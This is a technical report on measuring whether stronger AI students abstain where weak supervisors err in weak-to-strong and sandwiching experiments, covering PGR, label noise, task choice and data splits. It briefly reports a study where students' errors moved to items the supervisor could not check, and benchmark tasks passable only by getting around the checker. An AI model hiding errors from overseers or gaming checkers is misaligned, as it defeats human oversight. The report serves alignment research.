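# Measuring abstention quality in weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments

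## What the experiments are and what abstention means in them

Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments test how well a less capable party can supervise a more capable AI model. The supervisor is a smaller model in weak-to-strong experiments and usually a person without expertise in the task in sandwiching experiments. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use both designs because future models may produce work that no human can reliably check. Since researchers can't create that situation directly, they imitate it on a small scale, using a task whose correct answers they already have but withhold from both the supervisor and the model being supervised.

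Holding the answers back also lets the experimenter see exactly where the supervisor is wrong and check whether the stronger model abstains in those cases, meaning that it declines to answer.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The weak-to-strong design comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. It needs a task with a dataset and a score, and it has three steps. First, the experimenters fine-tune (further train) a small pretrained language model on examples with their true labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on new examples are the weak labels, some of which are wrong. Second, they fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Third, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. The score of this ceiling model represents what the larger model can do on the task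 under perfect supervision.

It is not obvious that the student should ever beat its supervisor, since its training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included. The hope is that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring the ability out. To measure how far this happens, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

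$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items. The supervisor labels 700 of them correctly, the student 830 and the ceiling model 900. The PGR is then (830 − 700) / (900 − 700) = 0.65. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles and on the preference data used for ChatGPT. With plain fine-tuning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth of it on the preference data. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks was about 0.25. An auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that strengthens the student's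 confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak label, raised it to nearly 0.8.

Because PGR is a ratio, a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors on a set of science questions. Under the weaker supervisor (64.7% accurate), their best method brought the student to 83.3%, a PGR of 0.65. Under the better one (83.8%), plain fine-tuning brought it to 88.1%, a PGR of 0.45. The second PGR is lower because the better supervisor left a smaller gap to close. PGR can also be negative. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the confidence loss that had worked well at OpenAI left the student less accurate than its supervisor, with a PGR of about −0.11.

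It is still the main number the field reports. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preference data and reached at most 0.23, while a team of nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' best methods then improved performance by half a point at production scale, which is within the noise.

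### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training text included a lot of medical information, but when asked about an illness, it tended to continue the text much as a random internet user might. The open problem was how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

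Cotra's formula places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The aim is to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as expert software engineers would. People who know little economics or physics might do the same with a model that answers long questions in those subjects, and people who are fluent in only English or only French might do so with a translation model.

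Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts try to get reliable performance from the model by any means except help from the experts, which rules out even existing written material. The experts come in only at the end of each cycle to judge how well the non-experts did, ideally by comparison with a model that the experts have supervised themselves. To simplify the protocol, the non-experts may talk to a fixed model instead of retraining it, and reference answers may replace the experts when the task has them. Bowman and colleagues used both simplifications in a first trial with human participants. Reference answers suit the study of abstention because they let the experimenter mark the supervisor right or wrong on every item, but they do not show how well the model could have done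 under an expert's supervision.

The two designs match closely: the non-experts correspond to the weak supervisor, the model they oversee to the strong student, and a model supervised by experts to the ceiling. They differ mostly in where researchers look for improvement. Work on scalable oversight, which Cotra's design is meant to test, tries to make the supervisor stronger, for example by having models criticise each other's answers. Weak-to-strong work leaves the supervisor weak and tries to make the student generalise well from poor labels. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that both should be evaluated the same way, as long as the model is not actively working against its overseers. They propose holding out the true answers in some domain, allowing any technique, and measuring how well the system does. A weaker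 language model can stand in for the human in this evaluation, and only that model may train on true labels from the domain.

The substitution makes experiments quick and cheap, but Burns and colleagues concede that the errors of small models may differ in kind from the errors people will make when they supervise much stronger systems. This matters for abstention in particular, because a student that abstains where a small model is wrong may not do so where a person is wrong.

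### What accuracy and PGR leave out

The supervisor-error region is the set of test items on which the supervisor's label differs from the true answer. In the example, it contains 300 of the 1,000 items. The student is wrong on 170 items, but the three accuracies don't determine how many of those 170 are in the region.

All 170 of the student's mistakes may be on items the supervisor also labels wrongly. The student has then corrected 130 of the supervisor's 300 errors, repeated the other 170 and added none of its own. Alternatively, the student may have corrected all 300 and made 170 mistakes on items the supervisor labels correctly. The PGR is 0.65 in both cases, but they are very different for a supervisor checking the student's answers. The supervisor's own judgement could catch mistakes on items it labels correctly. On a yes/no task, a mistake on an item it labels wrongly matches its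 own label, so the supervisor would accept it. Even a student with a PGR of 1 would make 100 mistakes, and the score would not identify which answers were wrong.

For yes/no tasks, the rate at which student and supervisor agree supplies some of the missing information. Agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy, plus the share of items on which the student repeats a supervisor error, minus the share on which the student errs alone. In the example, it would be 87% if all the student's mistakes lay inside the region and 53% if none did. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, more than half of the student's mistakes repeat the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy under plain fine-tuning. They also measured agreement separately on the items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students repeated fewer of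 these errors, and the confidence loss reduced the copying further.

The danger is greatest on items that the student could get right and the supervisor could not. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They sorted test items by whether the strong model, the weak model, both or neither "knew" the answer, counting an item as known when a model put more than 0.75 confidence on the right choice. Then they trained students to prefer harmless responses, with and without a conflicting objective, and collected the items that a student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. In almost every experiment, some of these items were known only to the strong model, and the effect grew with the gap in capability. Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the experiment doesn't support that word, because the score measures where errors fall and not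 intent, and the experimenters themselves supplied the conflicting objective. The experiment is still a good demonstration that errors can move to where the supervisor cannot see them.

The supervisor's average is also of little use for predicting what the student will inherit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a small mathematical example with two sets of weak supervisors that have the same average squared error (5) and the same overall spread of errors. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends entirely on whether the student can represent, and therefore copy, the large component of the supervisors' error.

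### Three things called abstention

The literature uses "abstention" for three different acts. Here it means only that the student declines to answer a test item, which is close to the ordinary sense. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as refusal to answer a query. They treat it as a spectrum that includes partial refusals, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. They list three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would violate human values. In an experiment where every item has a true answer, the relevant ground is lack of confidence, and refusals on safety grounds would make the count of abstentions harder to interpret.

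In other papers, abstention means not using some of the weak labels in training. Lang, Huang and Li train a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. Where the estimate is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer; elsewhere it trains on a smoothed version of the weak label. They describe this as abstaining from harmful weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which weak labels are correct, and trains the student on those. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Filtering can raise PGR, but the student may still answer every test item, so a high PGR doesn't show whether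 the student can abstain.

Abstention can also refer to a supervisor declining to judge. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies teachers that leave some examples unlabelled. One of these teachers is a crude rule that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student with good representations can learn from the labelled documents and do reasonably well on the rest. In that paper "coverage" means the part of the data that the teacher labels, whereas in this report it means the share of test items that the student answers.

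If the student in the example abstains on 200 of the 1,000 items, its coverage is 80%. *GLiDE* (2026) reserves "explicit abstention" for a model that has learned to choose an "I don't know" option, and uses "deferral" when the model's user discards answers below some level of confidence. Both count as abstention here, and "deferral" means only an abstention after which a named other party, such as an expert, decides the item. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction between systems that merely abstain and systems that hand the case to a human expert.

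### Two reasons to abstain

A student might abstain to avoid its own errors or to flag the items its supervisor gets wrong. The two aims call for the same behaviour when student and supervisor are both right or both wrong, but they conflict when only one is right. If only the student is right, the first aim calls for answering and the second for abstaining. If only the supervisor is right, the reverse holds.

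Abstaining where the supervisor is wrong conflicts with the purpose of weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues want the student to disagree with its supervisor in those cases. A student that abstained in all of them would make none of the corrections that could raise its performance gap recovered (PGR) above zero.

Which aim makes sense depends on what happens to the item afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compared two ways of training a model that may pass on a case. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes on item $i$ and 0 if it answers, let $c_i$ be the cost of the model's own answer, and let $d_i$ be the cost of the decision that the next party would make. The older method, rejection learning, charges a fixed price $\gamma$ for every pass, while learning to defer charges whatever the next party's decision costs:

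$$\text{reject: } \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,c_i + s_i\,\gamma\big] \qquad \text{defer: } \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,c_i + s_i\,d_i\big]$$

Their illustration is a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at spotting the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer, even though a rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass those cases to the doctor.

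The weak supervisor is in the doctor's position. If abstained items go back to the weak supervisor, it will get every item from the supervisor-error region wrong. If they go to an expert who is always right, $d_i$ is the same for every item. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives then coincide for suitable penalties, so the student need only consider its own chance of error. Flagging the supervisor's mistakes is useful when the supervisor's verdict would otherwise stand, either because the supervisor can overrule the student or because the weak labels are used to train another model. Experimenters therefore have to specify who receives the abstained items, and whose verdict stands when the student doesn't abstain, before they can call an abstention good.

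## Choosing a task on which the supervisor is clearly weaker

Testing whether a student abstains where its supervisor is wrong requires a supervisor that is wrong fairly often and a stronger model that could do better on the same items. Many well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) meet neither condition when both models are recent. The supervisor scores almost as well as the ceiling model, and many of its apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key.

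### How an easy task spoils the numbers

Suppose the supervisor gets 90% of 1,000 items right and the ceiling model 92%. An accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.95 percentage points for the supervisor and 0.86 for the ceiling model. The gap between them is only 2 points, so each standard error is about half the gap. A student that scores 91% has a PGR of 0.5, but a chance error of one point in its score would change the PGR to 0 or 1.

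A measured gap of 2 points might not even be real. If the two models took separate tests of 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points. Giving both models the same items narrows the interval somewhat. If the ceiling model alone is right on 50 items and the supervisor alone on 30, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is still far too wide for the denominator of the PGR. In the running example, where the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 90%, a one-point chance error in the student's score changes the PGR by only 0.05.

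Wrong reference labels do even more damage, because they collect in the supervisor-error region. Let $e$ be the share of items on which the supervisor is truly wrong and $\eta$ the share of reference labels that are wrong. On a yes/no task, the supervisor appears wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens at the rate

$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\,\eta$$

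The second term counts the items on which the supervisor is right and the label is wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of 1,000 items are wrong. On an easy task, where the supervisor is truly wrong on 5% of items, it appears wrong on about 77, of which 28 or 29 have bad labels. On a hard task, where it is truly wrong on 30%, it appears wrong on about 312, of which 21 have bad labels. More than a third of the region is spurious on the easy task, compared with about 7% on the hard one.

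A student that abstains on exactly the items its supervisor truly gets wrong should have a supervisor-error recall (the share of the region on which it abstains) of 100%. Label errors would lower the measured recall to 63% on the easy task and 93% on the hard one. They can also look like imitation, because when the answer key is wrong, a supervisor and a student that are both right appear to make the same mistake. Real label errors are probably not independent but clustered on confusing items, so these figures indicate the size of the problem but can't be used to correct for it.

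Recall also becomes imprecise when the region is small. For a recall of 0.5 and a region of $m$ items, the 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{0.25/m}$ either way, or about 6 points with 300 supervisor errors and 18 points with 30. With only 30, the student could plausibly be catching anywhere from a third to two thirds of its supervisor's errors. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 385 errors. That requires about 1,300 test items if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of them and 7,700 if it is wrong on 5%.

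These formulas treat the items as independent, but a common way of building yes/no tasks breaks that assumption. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into items that pair the question with one candidate answer, using equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. A thousand items may therefore come from only 500 questions. If the supervisor's errors always came in pairs, 300 errors would carry only as much information as 150 independent ones, and the interval would grow from 6 points to 8. Experimenters can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single items when they compute the interval.

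A task can also be too hard. In *Trust Functions*, one of the supervisors solved only about 4% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and the 8-billion-parameter student reached just 27% after training on true answers. On 1,000 such items, the supervisor would get about 960 wrong. A student that abstained on everything would have perfect recall on those errors, and 96% of its abstentions would fall on them. Only about 40 items would remain for measuring needless abstention. Such a supervisor is useful for stress-testing the filtering of training labels, which *Trust Functions* studies, but is poorly suited to measuring abstention.

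### Four checks before the experiment

A pilot sample with true answers will reveal most of these problems before anyone trains a student. The experimenter should report the accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling model with their confidence intervals, the size of the supervisor-error region, how often the ceiling model is right inside it, and how many of the reference labels there are correct when checked by hand. In the running example, the accuracies are 70% ± 2.8 points and 90% ± 1.9 points, so the gap is much larger than the sampling error, and the region has 300 items.

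The two accuracies set a minimum for how often the ceiling model is right inside the region. In the example, the ceiling model gets 900 items right and the supervisor gets 700, so the ceiling model must be right on at least 200 of the supervisor's 300 errors. On the task with accuracies of 90% and 92%, the minimum is only 20 out of 100. If the true figure were that low, the region would consist mostly of questions that neither model can answer. Abstaining there might show that the student can tell when it is likely to be wrong, but it would be little evidence of how the student handles bad supervision.

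The hand audit should concentrate on items that a model failed, because selecting for failure also selects for broken items. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks from a benchmark of command-line work that no AI agent had honestly passed. Only 78 remained candidates for being truly unsolved. Of the rest, 14 had a broken reference solution, 8 failed mainly because of infrastructure faults, and 4 could be passed only by getting around the automatic checker. For the other 21, the evidence did not establish that a solution was possible.

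Question sets have the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, by Gema, Leang and colleagues, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". It considers checking every question by hand prohibitively expensive for benchmarks the size of MMLU, which has over 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* method flags suspicious questions so that experts need to review only those. Its data record which models answered which questions correctly, and cover BoolQ, one of the datasets in the original weak-to-strong experiments.

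Auditing only the supervisor-error region takes much less work, since the region has 300 items in the example and a random 100 of them would give a fair estimate. The auditor should not see either model's answers. Items on which the supervisor and the ceiling model agree with each other but not with the key should be checked first, because a bad label on a yes/no task usually produces this pattern. But correcting only those items would overstate both models' accuracy, so the audit also needs a random sample from outside the region, where a wrong key can hide a real supervisor error.

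### What remains of the 2023 datasets

EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor (Qwen1.5) and an 8-billion-parameter student (Llama 3). It used 25 datasets: the 22 original language datasets, a second version of one of them, and two additions. It scored the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. PGR was positive on 21 datasets. The other four, three sets of ethics questions and the science set OpenBookQA, were uninformative because all three models, including the supervisor, scored above 0.999.

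A near-perfect score from such a small model is suspicious. In *Trust Functions*, a model of about the same size averaged only 61.9% on five multiple-choice datasets, including OpenBookQA, even after training on true answers. Perhaps the yes/no version of the questions reveals the answers through a quirk in how it was constructed.

The other 2023 sets can still provide a gap if the supervisor is small enough. On the same five sets, the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor in *Trust Functions* averaged 52.6%, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on true answers averaged 87.0%. But researchers have been moving to harder material. Lang and colleagues included Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Accuracy on both was much lower than on the older sets. *Trust Functions* adds contest mathematics and chess puzzles, and *DC-W2S* (2026) moves to reasoning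 in biology.

Anthropic researchers built three yes/no tasks for nine AI agents working on weak-to-strong training: predicting chat preferences, checking mathematics and checking code. They paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student because the gap between them was substantial, the supervisor still beat chance on the tasks, and each training run took less than two hours. Anthropic reports that the agents' most effective method, developed on chat data, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. Results on a single task are therefore weak evidence for a claim about a method, and there is no reason to expect abstention to be more stable across tasks than accuracy.

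### Ways to obtain a gap

Expert-written questions are the most direct source of a gap between people and models. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would be of little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting cases that the experts themselves later identified as flawed. It also reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted use of the web.

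Most model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives expert and non-expert accuracy on this subset as 65% and 34%, but those figures are for the full set. The Diamond questions were selected using the original reviewers' answers, which determined how those reviewers scored on the subset. New non-experts would probably do somewhat better than the original ones, so an experimenter has to measure their accuracy separately.

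GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. In late 2026 the highest score at Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer covers new models because scores have saturated. Saturation makes the test nearly useless for ranking the latest models but well suited to a sandwiching experiment, because the student can answer almost every question correctly while a human non-expert or an older model is mostly guessing. Vals AI's archive lists GPT-3.5 at 30.6% and versions of GPT-4o at 50% to 54%. Published scores are good enough for shortlisting supervisors. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, found that most developers' reported GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 were close to its own.

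Diamond's drawback is its small size. With GPT-4o as the supervisor, it yields fewer than 100 errors, so a recall of 0.5 has an interval of about 10 points either way. Human non-experts would make nearly 300 errors on the full set, which would narrow the interval to 6 points either way, but the full set includes questions on which the experts themselves failed or disagreed with the key. GPQA's format is also somewhat unrealistic, because every question has one correct option out of four, whereas the work that people will find hardest to supervise is likely to be open-ended.

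A smaller or older model is the cheapest weak supervisor, and it can label as many items as the experimenter wants. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, whose labels on MMLU were 70.2% accurate. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on the same task after fine-tuning on only about ten correct labels. The gap is more than 20 points, but it was so easy to close that it shows a weakness of the design, because a student that needs only ten examples already knows the task and just has to learn the format.

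Burns and colleagues call the underlying problem pretraining leakage. The strong model was pretrained on human text about these tasks, so its ability may be easier to bring out than knowledge that no human has written down. As a partial test, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models pretrained without labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet. A small model's errors may also differ from a person's, and this problem is harder to remove. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results look similar when third graders supervise the strongest models.

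Experimenters can also handicap a capable person. Mallen and Belrose describe the supervisors in some sandwiching experiments as "artificially hindered". If the handicap is a time limit, the same expert can supply the weak label under the limit and the reference answer with more time. But a hurried expert's mistakes are mostly oversights on long items, and the expert usually knows which answers were rushed. Someone who lacks the expertise often doesn't know which answers to doubt, so a time limit probably makes the supervisor's confidence more informative than it would be in the situation the experiment imitates.

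An experimenter can create a large, controllable gap between supervisor and model by withholding a document from the supervisor, for example by asking questions about a story that only the model may read. The supervisor knows exactly what is missing, and the model can supply it with a short quotation. If a model knew more than any human, no quotation could remove its advantage. Withholding a document is therefore better suited to testing how well a model can inform its supervisor than to testing what a model does when its supervisor cannot follow.

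For abstention, a sensible compromise is to run the large experiment with a small model as supervisor, then repeat it with non-experts on a few hundred GPQA-style questions. The second run gives wider confidence intervals, but it tests whether the result depends on errors peculiar to the small model.

### A task whose reference labels are disputed

All of these tasks have settled answers, which many real oversight problems lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) instead tests models on judging research. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

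Ten researchers produced the labels, with four scoring each group of three proposals. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of held-out colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that the rater held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that a strongly confident rater had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could recur. This brought estimated agreement to 77%. Comparing only with colleagues who had scored both proposals gives 83%, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

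We can roughly estimate how this affects the supervisor-error region. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two raters are independently right with the same probability $a$. They agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which equals 0.77 when $a$ is about 0.87, so about 13% of the labels would be wrong. A supervisor that is truly wrong on 30% of the pairs would then appear wrong on about 32 of the 92, and 8 or 9 of those would have wrong labels. The interval for a recall of 0.5 would extend 17 percentage points either way, and further in practice because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. The labels may be more accurate than this because they come from the more confident raters, but it is doubtful that every pair has a right answer.

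TASTE also lacks a strong student. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%, with intervals of roughly 10 points either way. Almost all of these scores are statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so there is no reliable gap for a student to recover.

The filtering also makes the benchmark less useful for studying abstention, because it removes the pairs on which researchers were unsure or scored the proposals close together, where a model would have most reason to abstain. The raw ratings, which Baig and colleagues offer to AI safety researchers on request, would make a better test. An experimenter could use them to see whether a model abstains more often where experts disagree, without having to declare either side wrong.

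### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Once the task is settled, accuracy alone is still a poor guide to the choice of supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the source of the earlier example in which equally accurate sets of supervisors left a student with an error of 3 or 6, explains why with a simple model. Write the supervisor's answers as $g = f + e$, where $f$ is the truth and $e$ the supervisor's error. The student can represent only some functions. Training on $g$ keeps the part of it that the student can represent, which the projection $P$ picks out, and drops the rest. The student's squared error is then

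$$\|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

The first term is the error that would remain even with true labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits, and it can differ widely between supervisors with the same total error.

Unlabelled data is not enough to determine whether a student will improve on its supervisor. The paper constructs two possible sets of true labels for which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one set and 3 lower under the other. Without some true labels, no procedure can do better than a coin toss in the worst case at determining whether the training helped.

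The theorems assume squared error and a student that responds linearly to its labels, but a fine-tuned language model does not respond linearly. The experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Early experiments by Burns and colleagues provide some support from real language models. Students trained by simulated supervisors generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

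The pattern of a supervisor's errors could have a large effect on abstention. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 300 of the 1,000 items, but one is wrong whenever a question contains a negation, while the other's mistakes follow no pattern. A student can learn the negation rule, and will then probably give those wrong answers with confidence and seldom abstain. It has no rule to learn from the scattered mistakes, so it has a better chance of using its own knowledge and either answering correctly or expressing doubt. The accuracy and the size of the region are the same for both supervisors, but the recall may be very different. Experimenters should therefore use at least two supervisors of matched accuracy, preferably models from different families or one model and one group of people, and report the abstention results for each separately.

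## Keeping the true answers out of reach

After choosing the task and the supervisors, the experimenter divides the items into sets and decides who may see which answers. True answers that reach the wrong party inflate the student's accuracy. They can also change which items count as supervisor errors, which distorts every abstention score that depends on those errors.

### Four sets of items

An abstention experiment needs four non-overlapping sets of items. The weak supervisor trains on the supervisor set and the strong student on the student set. The experimenter uses the threshold set to choose the confidence level below which the student abstains, and the scoring set to measure the result. In the running example, the scoring set is the 1,000 test items.

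| Set | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Use of the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor set | trains on items and true answers | sees nothing | training the supervisor |
| Student set | labels the items | trains on items and weak labels | training the ceiling model |
| Threshold set | labels the items | answers with a confidence | depends on the threshold rule |
| Scoring set | labels the items | answers or abstains | scoring, once |

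Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for each step and 5,000 for testing. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) divides its data in a similar way and keeps human annotations for the final evaluation. Three sets are enough to measure accuracy, but measuring abstention requires a fourth for choosing the threshold, because a threshold chosen on the test set would fit that set's chance features and look better than it is.

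The threshold set should have at least several hundred items. If the student answers 400 of 500 threshold items and 10% of those answers are wrong, the 95% interval for that error rate extends about 3 percentage points either way. A threshold chosen for a 10% error rate could therefore easily have a 13% error rate on new items.

The supervisor must not label the items it trained on, because it may have memorised their answers. A supervisor that gets 70% of new items right could get nearly all of its training items right. The student would then be training on labels that are almost all correct, and the experiment would no longer test weak supervision.

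Related items have to stay in the same set for a similar reason. Suppose the supervisor has trained on a question paired with its correct answer. If the same question appears in the scoring set with a wrong answer, the supervisor can reject that answer from memory, and the supervisor-error region loses an error it would otherwise have included. Burns and colleagues kept all items with the same question or premise in the same half. This rule should also cover questions about the same passage and reworded copies of a question.

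The experimenter also has to save the supervisor's label for every scoring item. Accuracy and PGR can be computed from totals alone, but without the individual labels nobody can find the supervisor's 300 errors among the 1,000 items. Burns and colleagues saved these labels to measure how often student and supervisor agreed. The supervisor's probabilities are worth saving too, since they show whether it was confidently wrong or nearly undecided. Lost labels can be regenerated if the supervisor is a model whose exact weights survive, but not if it is a person who has since seen the answers.

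The student should not see the supervisor's labels on the threshold and scoring sets. If it did, it could abstain whenever its own answer differed from the label. That would measure how well it reviews a label it is shown, but the experiment should test whether it can tell from the item alone that its supervisor is likely to be wrong.

### Which labels may set the threshold

The experimenter could set the threshold with true labels, with true labels for easier items only, or with weak labels only. Each choice matches a different situation in which people might use the model.

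Setting the abstention threshold with true labels on items like those in the scoring set corresponds to a deployment in which experts can check a random sample of the student's work. The resulting threshold shows how useful the student's confidence could be if such a check were possible. It serves much the same purpose for abstention as the ceiling model does for accuracy, and presenting it as something a weak supervisor achieved would be misleading.

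Having true labels only for easier items matches a deployment in which people can check simple cases but not hard ones. This is probably the closest match to the problem that motivates the research, though a threshold that works on easy items may fail on harder ones. Similarly, when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easier chess puzzles, the models improved on the average test puzzle but not on hard ones.

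The experimenter should define "easy" by something other than the supervisor's success, such as a puzzle's published rating or a question's school grade. If easy items are defined as those the supervisor gets right, the threshold set will contain no supervisor errors, and the threshold won't reflect how the student behaves on items the supervisor gets wrong.

Weak labels correspond to a deployment in which nobody can check anything, but they measure how often the student disagrees with the supervisor instead of how often it is wrong. Suppose the threshold set has the same proportions as the running example, with 170 student mistakes per 1,000 items. Suppose also that 120 of these mistakes repeat the supervisor's errors and 50 are the student's own. On a yes/no task, the student then disagrees with the supervisor on 230 items: the 180 supervisor errors it corrected and its own 50 mistakes.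 Its error rate measured against the weak labels is 23% instead of 17%, and most of these apparent errors are correct answers.

Setting the threshold to minimise this apparent error rate makes the student more likely to abstain on its corrections. In the extreme case, it abstains on all 230 disagreements and answers the other 770 items. Its error rate against the weak labels is then zero, but it is still wrong on 120 of the 770 (15.6%), hardly better than before. It has also abstained on 180 of the supervisor's 300 errors, a supervisor-error recall of 60%, so its abstentions mainly flag the supervisor's mistakes rather than its own.

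An experimenter can avoid using labels by fixing the coverage. For example, the student might answer the 80% of items on which it is most confident, with the cut-off taken from its confidence on unlabelled threshold items. This rule doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, but it is easy to apply in deployment and makes students easy to compare.

Since changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the student, there is little reason to report results for only one of these rules. The difference between the results with true labels and with weak labels shows how much the lack of true answers worsens the results. But if the experiment is supposed to represent a deployment without true answers, they also must not be used in any other decision about the student, including when to stop its training.

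### How the truth leaks back

An experimenter who never shows either model a true answer can still leak the answers by using them to choose between versions of the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they scored students against the true answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

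They also measured how much PGR could improve if true labels were used only to decide when to stop training. On the ChatGPT preference data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked typically added about 5 percentage points to PGR. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end and 10 compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop. In the running example, 15 points of PGR would be 30 of the 1,000 items.

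Burns and colleagues call stopping by true labels "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. Part of the gain may be noise, since the highest point of a fluctuating curve tends to overstate the true accuracy. The confidence loss made the choice of labels matter less. With a large gap between the models, stopping by true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points under plain fine-tuning and only about 5 with the confidence loss.

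This leak could be worse for abstention than the accuracy figures suggest. Using true labels to decide when to stop training cuts off the period in which the student learns to repeat its supervisor's errors. A student stopped in time would probably also be less confident in those errors and so abstain on more of them, but nobody could have known when to stop without the true answers.

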